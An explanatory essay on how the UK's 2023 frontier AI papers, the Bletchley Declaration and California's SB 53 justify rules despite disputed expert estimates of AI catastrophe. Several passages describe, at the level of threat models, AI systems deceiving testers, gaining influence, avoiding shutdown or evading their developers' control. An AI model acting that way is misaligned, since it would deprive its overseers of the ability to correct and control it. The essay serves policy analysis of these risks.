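# Justifying frontier AI rules without agreed probabilities of catastrophe

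## The problem: large possible harms and no agreed probability

Governments use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Since 2023 the British government, the countries that met that year at Bletchley Park in England, and the State of California have all justified action on these models by citing the very great harm they could do. Officials often write of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm, such as an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help. An existential risk is larger still, and the UK government defined it in 2023 as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse.

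No AI system has yet caused harm on either scale, and people who study the question put the probability anywhere from next to nothing to near certainty. Their estimates differ a thousandfold, which makes rules against such harm hard to justify. A road safety minister can point to last year's deaths, and a finance minister can cite a forecast that most economists would recognise, but a minister proposing frontier AI rules has neither. Governments have mostly justified these rules by saying that a disaster could happen. Whether that is enough depends on how one argues that a possible harm is worth paying to prevent.

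### When the odds are known

A town deciding whether to build a flood wall faces an easier version of the problem. Suppose a serious flood would do $200 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, based on a long run of gauge readings. Without a wall, flood damage would average 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year. A wall would cost $1 million a year to build and maintain, and would cut the chance of a flood to 0.1%, reducing average damage to $200,000 a year. The total would then be $1.2 million a year, so the town should build the wall.

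Each of those totals is an expected loss, which is the option's cost plus the size of the harm multiplied by its probability under that option. "Choose the option with the smallest expected loss" is a decision rule, a way of picking an option given the possible outcomes and whatever is known about their likelihood.

Now suppose a new dam upstream has changed the river, so the town can no longer rely on its gauge readings. One engineer puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.1% and another at 5%, but both agree that the wall would stop nine floods in ten. If the chance is 0.1%, the town expects to lose $200,000 a year without the wall and $1.02 million with it, so the wall is a waste of money. If the chance is 5%, the expected losses are $10 million without the wall and $2 million with it, so the wall is clearly worth building. The rule is still clear, but the town can't apply it without a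 defensible probability. The council must either find one or use a rule that doesn't need one. Several such rules exist, but they don't all lead to the same decision.

### Risk, uncertainty and plain disagreement

The American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between these situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that can be measured, either by reasoning from the set-up, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. In his example, a champagne maker loses a fairly steady share of bottles to bursting and treats the loss as a cost of business. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to have a set of similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, but he has no record of similar cases to check it against.

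Catastrophe from AI is a case of what Knight called uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, recently put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him calling any such figure "a wild guess".

Some theorists doubt that decision-makers should care whether an outcome's probability can be estimated by counting past cases. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they assigned a probability to every outcome, including those with no past cases. On this view, a government that will pay one sum to avert an AI disaster but refuses to pay a larger one has already shown roughly what odds it assumes. That seems right, but Ramsey's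 and Savage's results guarantee only that the probability is consistent with the person's other choices. Two consistent people can assign the same disaster probabilities of 0.01% and 50%, and a minister can't use the theory to decide which of them to believe.

Expert estimates can also span a wide range either because each expert is uncertain or because confident experts disagree. Ten engineers might each say that the yearly chance of a flood is between 0.1% and 5% and that they can't narrow it further. Or five might be sure it is 0.1% and five sure it is 5%. A newspaper would report the same range for both groups. But the first group needs new readings from the river, while the second might make progress by comparing their evidence, since at least half of them must be wrong.

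Experts have a good deal of uncertainty about their own AI forecasts, and they also disagree a good deal with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each of these accounted for about half of the variation across all the forecasts of a standing panel of experts. The questions ranged well beyond catastrophe, so the even split may not hold for extinction in particular.

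### What the surveys asked, and what people answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has produced the best-known estimates. In 2022 it polled 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. A year later, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was again 5%. A reanalysis by Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found a mean of 16.2% and a range of 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of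 answers.

The team expected wording to matter, so they gave different versions of the question to different random groups. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking instead about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome raised it to 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause that outcome, and one way can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since each group saw only its own version. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

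The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would beat humans at every *task* by 2047, but the same chance that they could do every *occupation* only by 2116. The gap of nearly seventy years is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and her co-authors could not explain it, and suspected that much of it came from how the questions were framed.

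Some critics object to the extinction question itself. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argues that asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. A survey can test this by not mentioning extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and one question was "What worries you most about AI?" The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". But a researcher's top worry doesn't show what probability they assign to extinction. Someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, which is happening now.

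The other landmark is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to see what would happen if people who disagreed had a reason to argue. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters worked through four stages of deliberation, with rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events over short periods. After months in which each group could read the other's arguments, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, roughly eight times lower.

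For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to look for the source of their disagreement. The sceptics finished with a median probability of about 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group finished at about 20%, both close to where they had started. The gap looks much more like a disagreement between two views of the world than uncertainty that both groups shared.

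Experts may disagree about the risk partly because some know more about AI safety than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

Nobody can score superforecasters on forecasts of catastrophe. If they give their predicted winners a 75% chance in each of a hundred elections, one can count how many of those candidates won, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of them. At such small probabilities, the form of the question can also affect the answer more than anything else does. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer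 was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave some examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median fell below one in ten million.

### The newest panels

Estimates made in 2025 and 2026, when AI was far stronger than before, have not converged. The best single source is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers that the institute's standing panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, who usually give lower estimates than experts, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. California's law sets a similar threshold for deaths but a far lower one for damage, at $1 billion.

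The panel then considered a much bigger disaster, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at cognitive and physical work. The figures for the same disaster by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The same experts, in the same three weeks, therefore gave answers ranging from under a tenth of a percent to well over half. These answers are consistent, because a "risk of catastrophe" has no probability until someone specifies the size of the harm, the date and the assumed pace of progress.

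MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on a separate exercise in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers worked on the study, defines such outcomes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks above 10% fell to 5. For dangerous AI capabilities alone, the estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual.

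This is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if it came by 2050 at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% gives roughly a 16% chance of *any* AI-driven event of 50 deaths or $100 billion in about the same five years. The MIT study's respondents may have counted losses that build up gradually as well as single events, or the two groups may simply disagree.

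Narrower questions may do better, because researchers can sometimes check part of the answer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. These estimates imply 300, 1,500 and 400 expected deaths a year, which a minister could compare with a budget. The forecasts still call for caution, because the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but existing models already did when the researchers ran the test.

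Individual researchers' numbers, which tend to make headlines, are the hardest to compare. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for human extinction, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A forecast like Williams's depends on what governments do, so a government can't simply use it to decide whether to act.

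### Why an average doesn't settle it

Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on which average is used. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) is 12.2%, about fourteen times the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product), which is 0.87%.

The two means are also sensitive to different experts. If the most worried expert moves from 50% to 99%, the arithmetic mean jumps to 22%, while the geometric mean rises only to 1.0%. If the calmest expert moves from 0.01% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than half, to 0.35%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answer. Some respondents to the 2023 survey did answer 0%, so anyone taking a geometric mean of those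 answers must first decide what to put in place of the zeros.

There are decent arguments for both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If the five experts hold rival theories and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. If they are all making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels the errors better. The choice of average therefore depends on whether the experts' estimates differ because of rival theories or because of noise, and the evidence is that both contribute.

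No formula can correct for an unrepresentative panel either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample. Close agreement can also mislead. Kauk put the original question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers' answers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models were probably reproducing an average of what people had already written.

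People do make decisions without an agreed probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national-security leaders, found that 61% judged a catastrophe caused by AI to be at least as probable as their own threshold for a push to keep the United States ahead in AI. These respondents were using a rough decision rule, comparing a guess with a threshold they had chosen.

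Governments have been less explicit about their lines. In October 2023 the UK government published papers on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI before an international summit on AI safety. On 1 November the governments at that summit issued the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the harm such models could do and the need to cooperate to address it. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

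## What the UK papers and the Bletchley Declaration said in 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two annexes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented them in a speech the next day. The summit produced a joint declaration by 28 countries and the European Union, along with written summaries of its discussions. None of these texts is law, and none puts a figure on the chance of a catastrophe. They describe the danger in much the same words but differ on what governments should do about it.

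### "Regardless of likelihood"

The main paper is the UK government's *Frontier AI*. Its PDF version is titled *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), and its subtitle, "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", gives the paper's conclusion. Officials wrote it to support the summit and noted that it "does not represent a policy position" of the government. Eight outside experts commented on the text, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. Bengio, who fears a catastrophe, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who has long criticised inflated claims about AI.

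Officials grouped the dangers into societal harms (such as biased decisions and lost jobs), misuse (such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons) and loss of control. They thought people could lose control in two ways, one of which would make the other easier. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because it is cheaper or because their competitors do, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might act to gain influence. For this to happen, a system would need a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. Officials saw early signs of the ability in the models of 2023, some of which could keep up a lie in a simple deception game, but they judged those models too weak to pose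 a significant risk.

The officials reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but did not resolve the disagreement. They described "many experts thinking the likelihood is very low", and others arguing that the subject distracts from present harms. They also wrote that many experts saw such a loss of control as "a real possibility" that might be permanent and catastrophic. Because the officials used "many" for both groups, a reader can't tell which was larger. The same expert could even belong to both, since a person can think an event very unlikely and still a real possibility.

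In the footnotes, officials cited only one article for the sceptical view, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose title calls for a focus on AI's real harms instead of "End-of-Humanity Hype". For the worried view, they named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whose signatories included the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 AI professors.

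Officials were more willing to use numbers about timing. They cited surveys in which the median researcher put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 at more than 10%, but also noted criticism of those surveys.

In the conclusion, the officials acknowledged that some people think loss of control is very unlikely, or that advanced systems would be easy to control. They still wrote that "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research", because the risks could amplify one another and do significant harm if nobody addressed them. "These risks" include bias and disinformation, which were already happening, so "regardless of likelihood" makes little difference for much of the list, but the argument for researching loss of control depends on it. Taken literally, the phrase would justify research into any danger, however remote. The officials more likely meant that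 research costs so little compared with the harm that both camps should want it.

They also made an argument that doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe. A company that releases an unsafe model bears only part of the harm, much as a polluter does, so competing developers will tend to spend too little on safety. This is a standard economic case for government involvement, and it would hold even if AI could do nothing worse than enable fraud and give bad medical advice. It doesn't establish how much a government should spend on guarding against anything worse.

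### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The most quoted sentence at the summit comes from the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, prepared the annex between April and September 2023 with help from more than 50 experts, and labelled it "Not a statement of government policy".

The office wrote in its summary that, because of the "significant uncertainty", there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways its makers didn't intend. The summary then added, "However, many experts see this as highly unlikely." The body of the annex leaves out misuse and reports that many experts see "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

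The office also set out what such a disaster would take. A model would first need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, either because people handed it over or because the model acquired it. It would then have to use that control while defeating every countermeasure. The office described three routes that researchers had proposed:

- A self-improving system pursues its goal against human interests and avoids being switched off.
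- One company gains such a lead that its model runs several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People come to depend irreversibly on systems that they don't fully understand.

In paragraph 20, the office came closest to explaining why it gave no figure, calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It argued that forecasts rest on assumptions about the future, often draw on too narrow a pool of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They may also miss what happens when people combine several AI systems, or when laws and public attitudes change. In the next paragraph, the office made similar criticisms of expert surveys, which use different definitions and can have small samples and biased selection.

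These criticisms are fair, but the paragraph is about forecasts of AI progress, so using them to explain the missing probability of catastrophe is an inference. Nor are they a reason to prefer words to numbers, since "highly unlikely" is also a forecast, and it came from a few dozen experts the office had chosen.

The office did give figures for when advanced AI might arrive. It reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068. Its own experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Its footnotes list the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but the office didn't include that survey's 5% estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction.

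### Five stories instead of odds

The office instead gave policymakers five scenarios for 2030. It built them by varying five things that experts considered both uncertain and important: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents, and by 2030 intelligence services are learning of terrorists who want to make bioweapons with them. "AI disrupts the workforce" is about unemployment and a public backlash, and "AI 'Wild West'" is about fraud and other crime on a scale that overwhelms the authorities. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a system that seems to match people at almost any mental task, and its testers can't be sure it isn't hiding things from them. "AI disappoints" describes slow progress and investors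 losing interest.

The five scenarios are for testing policies. "Scenarios are not predictions," the office wrote, and it gave no probabilities for them. A minister can ask how a proposed rule would fare in each scenario and prefer a rule that does tolerably well in all five, without knowing how likely each one is.

The selection has a weakness, though. The office left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable", because most of its experts thought governments would have to intervene to deal with the risks fully. It also left new government interventions out of the scenarios so that readers could test their own. Testing a strict rule against these five scenarios therefore shows plenty of harm the rule might prevent, but much less of what would be lost under the rule if AI turned out well without it. "AI disappoints" comes closest to such a benign scenario, but even there criminals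 misuse AI and faulty systems hurt people.

The Government Office for Science published the scenarios in full in 2025, in the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, again warning that they were not predictions. It used the same method for a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, but raised the number of uncertainties to six, explaining that AI had "changed profoundly" since 2023.

Annex A, which is not a policy paper, mentions that governments could require developers to report the training of large models, carry out safety assessments and be more open about their work. The office thought that understanding the risks early would help governments make good decisions "without overly restricting the potential benefits". It also warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" would be inefficient.

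### Annex B, where officials did grade the risks

The second annex shows that British officials could say how likely they thought something was. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws partly on intelligence assessments and uses set phrases to grade many of its judgements. Generative AI would "almost certainly" make it easier for unskilled attackers to do things that had been beyond them. Criminals were "highly likely" to take up the technology as fast as everyone else. Generative AI was "unlikely" to automate computer hacking fully by 2025, and open-source models were "highly unlikely" to overtake the leading commercial ones by then. There was a "realistic possibility" that generative AI would speed up work in fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing. Both annexes reproduce the probability yardstick, the scale British intelligence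 analysts use to tie such phrases to percentages.

Officials could do this because they looked only about 18 months ahead and mostly judged fairly definite events. They chose the short period because the technology was hard to assess. Anyone can now check whether open-source models had overtaken commercial ones by 2025, but there is no similar check for an existential threat at an unspecified date.

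Even Annex B stopped grading likelihood as the harms got larger. It said that generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and that it "could accelerate" the fall in other barriers to such attacks. Neither phrase is on the yardstick. The annex did grade its reassurance that terrorists' dependence on physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. It therefore recorded how confident officials were about the obstacle, but not how likely they thought an attack was.

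### What Sunak concluded

Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society, that humanity might lose control of AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also said that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious. Since the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks, he said, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

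Sunak's statement comes closest of the British texts to giving a decision rule. Under that rule, a government should act against even an unlikely harm if the harm is large enough and credible people warn of it. He didn't say how large the harm must be, or whether the duty would lapse below some probability.

The rule also leaves open what action to take. Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", partly because he wanted a presumption in favour of innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He therefore treated uncertainty as a reason not to legislate, but not as an excuse for doing nothing. These positions are compatible if the action is mainly to find out more, as Sunak's mostly was. He pointed to £100 million already invested in a taskforce, announced an AI Safety Institute to test new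 models, and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change.

### How scientists took it

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with expert comments, gathered reactions from about twenty people in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. They disagreed about what the government had said and whether it was right. Stuart Armstrong saw a "bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity", a problem his company, Aligned AI, sells work on. Commenting on the same release, Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought that the papers and the speech showed attention moving away from existential risk towards "more real risks" such as misuse. When a text asserts only that something is possible, readers seem to have a lot of room to interpret it as they expect.

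Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made the sharpest objection to the substance. He was glad that the government would not rush, and thought it premature to regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats" when researchers disagreed so much. He also thought that his team's work, which the officials had cited, was evidence against the threat. His team argued that language models' surprising new abilities come from following examples in the prompt, from memory and from skill with language, not from reasoning that emerges on its own. He said companies could therefore deploy such models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities. The officials had treated the same question as unsettled.

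His reassurance has held up less well than his theory. He predicted that making models bigger would probably not, by itself, teach them to reason. That may still be true, since developers have also changed how they train models. But today's models do reason through long problems, and a government that had relied on his evidence to rule out danger would have had to reconsider.

Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham didn't think the papers over-hyped the risks, and wanted safeguards "well before we approach certainty that superintelligence is around the corner". She argued that governments couldn't wait for evidence of harm, especially with open-source models, because nobody can add guardrails to them or track their use after release. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent", but he also wanted early action because international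 rules take so long to negotiate. He said talks should begin at once and rejected Sunak's idea of waiting for full understanding.

Others criticized the government's focus on extinction, its reluctance to regulate, or both. Mike Cook of King's College London said that talk of extinction distracted from present harms and that avoiding regulation to attract big companies would hurt the public. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the long-term risks "far-fetched" but wanted earlier regulation, noting that Europe wrote data protection rules in 1995, long before the technology they now govern existed. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds said Sunak's proposals would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm. Support for regulation didn't always depend on belief in existential risk, since someone who thinks extinction far-fetched can still want strict laws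 for the sake of fairness or privacy.

Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who had advised on Annex A, came closest to giving a probability when she called extinction "far less likely than job disruption by AI". None of the people quoted asked the government for a figure.

### What the signatories agreed

On 1 November the governments at Bletchley Park issued the statement that Sunak had wanted, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its key sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They wrote that the dangers were hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understood what the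 models could do.

The Declaration has no counterpart to "highly unlikely" and doesn't mention extinction or an existential threat. It doesn't define "catastrophic" either, so each government could sign with its own idea of how much harm the word meant. That must have helped so varied a group to agree. The European signatories were the EU, the UK, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States, Canada, Brazil and Chile signed from the Americas, and China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Australia signed from Asia and the Pacific. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

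They undertook to:

- intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, and bring in more countries, so as to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on its risks
- build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and keep it current as models improve
- develop their own risk-based policies, which may differ from country to country, including more openness from developers, better tests and more expertise within government
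- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

The signatories also affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. The Declaration is a political statement and placed no obligations on companies. Most of its promises are to learn more and to talk to one another. Where it allows for firmer action, it leaves the decision to each government through the words "as appropriate". The signatories called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of how to address them. Sunak similarly welcomed agreement on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI" in the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development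 of frontier AI* (2023).

### The same sentence beside a possible pause

At least one group at the summit went further. The first day consisted of eight roundtables, and the British government discussed the main points from them with the chairs before publishing them in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It did so as host of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document".

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. Its summary states that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. It then repeats, almost word for word, the Annex A sentence that there was "currently insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. But it adds that "more substantive action in the near term" may be suitable,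 which might include greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause".

A week earlier, the Government Office for Science had included the same sentence in an annex to a paper that called for more research, next to a warning not to neglect present harms. No one could have predicted from that sentence alone which of these measures it would be used to support.

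Annex A followed the sentence by saying that many experts thought the threat highly unlikely, whereas the roundtable summary says only that AI researchers were actively discussing the question, without indicating how likely they thought the threat was. The roundtable also added that a pause would let people "enjoy the existing benefits of AI whilst work continues to understand safety", so on this view society would lose only the gains from newer models, and only for a time. Someone who expects those gains to be huge, or who doubts that a pause could be lifted, would reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

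The summary is tentative. Action "may be suitable" and "may include" restrictions, and its success would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. The discussion paper's call for research is much firmer. But a pause was under consideration, and the argument for it started from the same admission of ignorance.

The summary of another roundtable, chaired by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, describes companies' own safety policies as "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards and regulation. This is in tension with Sunak's reluctance to regulate a few days earlier. One point from a discussion led by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, was that "the burden of proof on safety should remain with the vendors of AI". At the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, the "existential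 threat" was to democracy, human rights and equality, rather than one of extinction or collapse, and it came from AI that already existed.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the burden of proof came up again on the second day, when someone suggested that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Under such a rule, "insufficient evidence to rule out" a catastrophe would be enough to keep a model off the market. Participants left this idea, along with proposals to put companies' voluntary promises into law, for later summits in South Korea and France.

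The countries at the summit agreed to more modest steps. Ten of them, with the EU and ten AI companies, took part in the session behind the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but China did not. The governments committed to developing their own tests, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. All the countries also backed a report on the state of the science, with Bengio leading the writing.

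## How California's SB 53 measures harm but not likelihood

The governments at Bletchley Park left it to later summits to decide whether companies' safety promises should become law, but California didn't wait. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the first American statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. A law must be exact enough for a company to tell whether it is breaking it. SB 53 sets minimum figures for the severity of a harm, the computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue, but none for the likelihood of the harm.

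### "There is concern that"

American legislatures often begin a statute with findings, which explain why they are acting but impose no duties. In the SB 53 finding about danger, legislators wrote that unless developers work with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", "there is concern that" advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". They gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

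In this finding, the Legislature states as fact only that people are concerned. Their concern is that AI systems could have capabilities that would create a risk, which might or might not end in harm. Someone who thought this concern was baseless could still accept the finding, since many people undoubtedly have it.

SB 53 contains neither the phrase "cannot be ruled out" nor the British wording, "insufficient evidence to rule out". The Government Office for Science described the evidence and added that many experts thought the threat highly unlikely. California's legislators described opinion instead, without indicating how many people were concerned or how likely those people thought a disaster was.

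### What the law counts

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident. In that incident the model must have done one of three things:

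- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and they didn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. They also required the harm to come from a "single incident", which excludes a good deal. If a model running on its own defrauded a million people of $2,000 each over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well see a million thefts rather than one incident. An earlier draft also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fitted this case better.

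These thresholds are low compared with the dangers that worried British officials in 2023. One explosion at a chemical plant can injure more than 50 people. A company could therefore believe that extinction is almost impossible and still have a catastrophic risk to manage under SB 53.

SB 53 also uses exact figures to define whom it covers. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer", which has most of the duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these three definitions, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

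### "Foreseeable" and "material"

Only the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition bear on likelihood. The Legislature didn't define them, but American courts have long used both.

In negligence cases, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. The California Supreme Court discussed how likely the harm must be in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), after a car hit a man in a roadside phone booth whose door, he said, had jammed. The court held that a harm can be foreseeable without being more probable than not, as long as a reasonably thoughtful person would take the danger into account. It left a jury to decide whether this accident met the test.

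"Material" means roughly "important enough to matter to the decision at hand". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the US Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A small chance of something enormous can be material when the same chance of something minor isn't. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), investors complained that the maker of a cold remedy hadn't told them about reports of users losing their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test of materiality.

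Courts that had percentages in front of them haven't drawn a consistent line either. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about what surgeons must tell patients, a federal appeals court cited two earlier rulings, one that required a doctor to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss and another that found for a doctor who hadn't mentioned a 1.5% chance of losing an eye.

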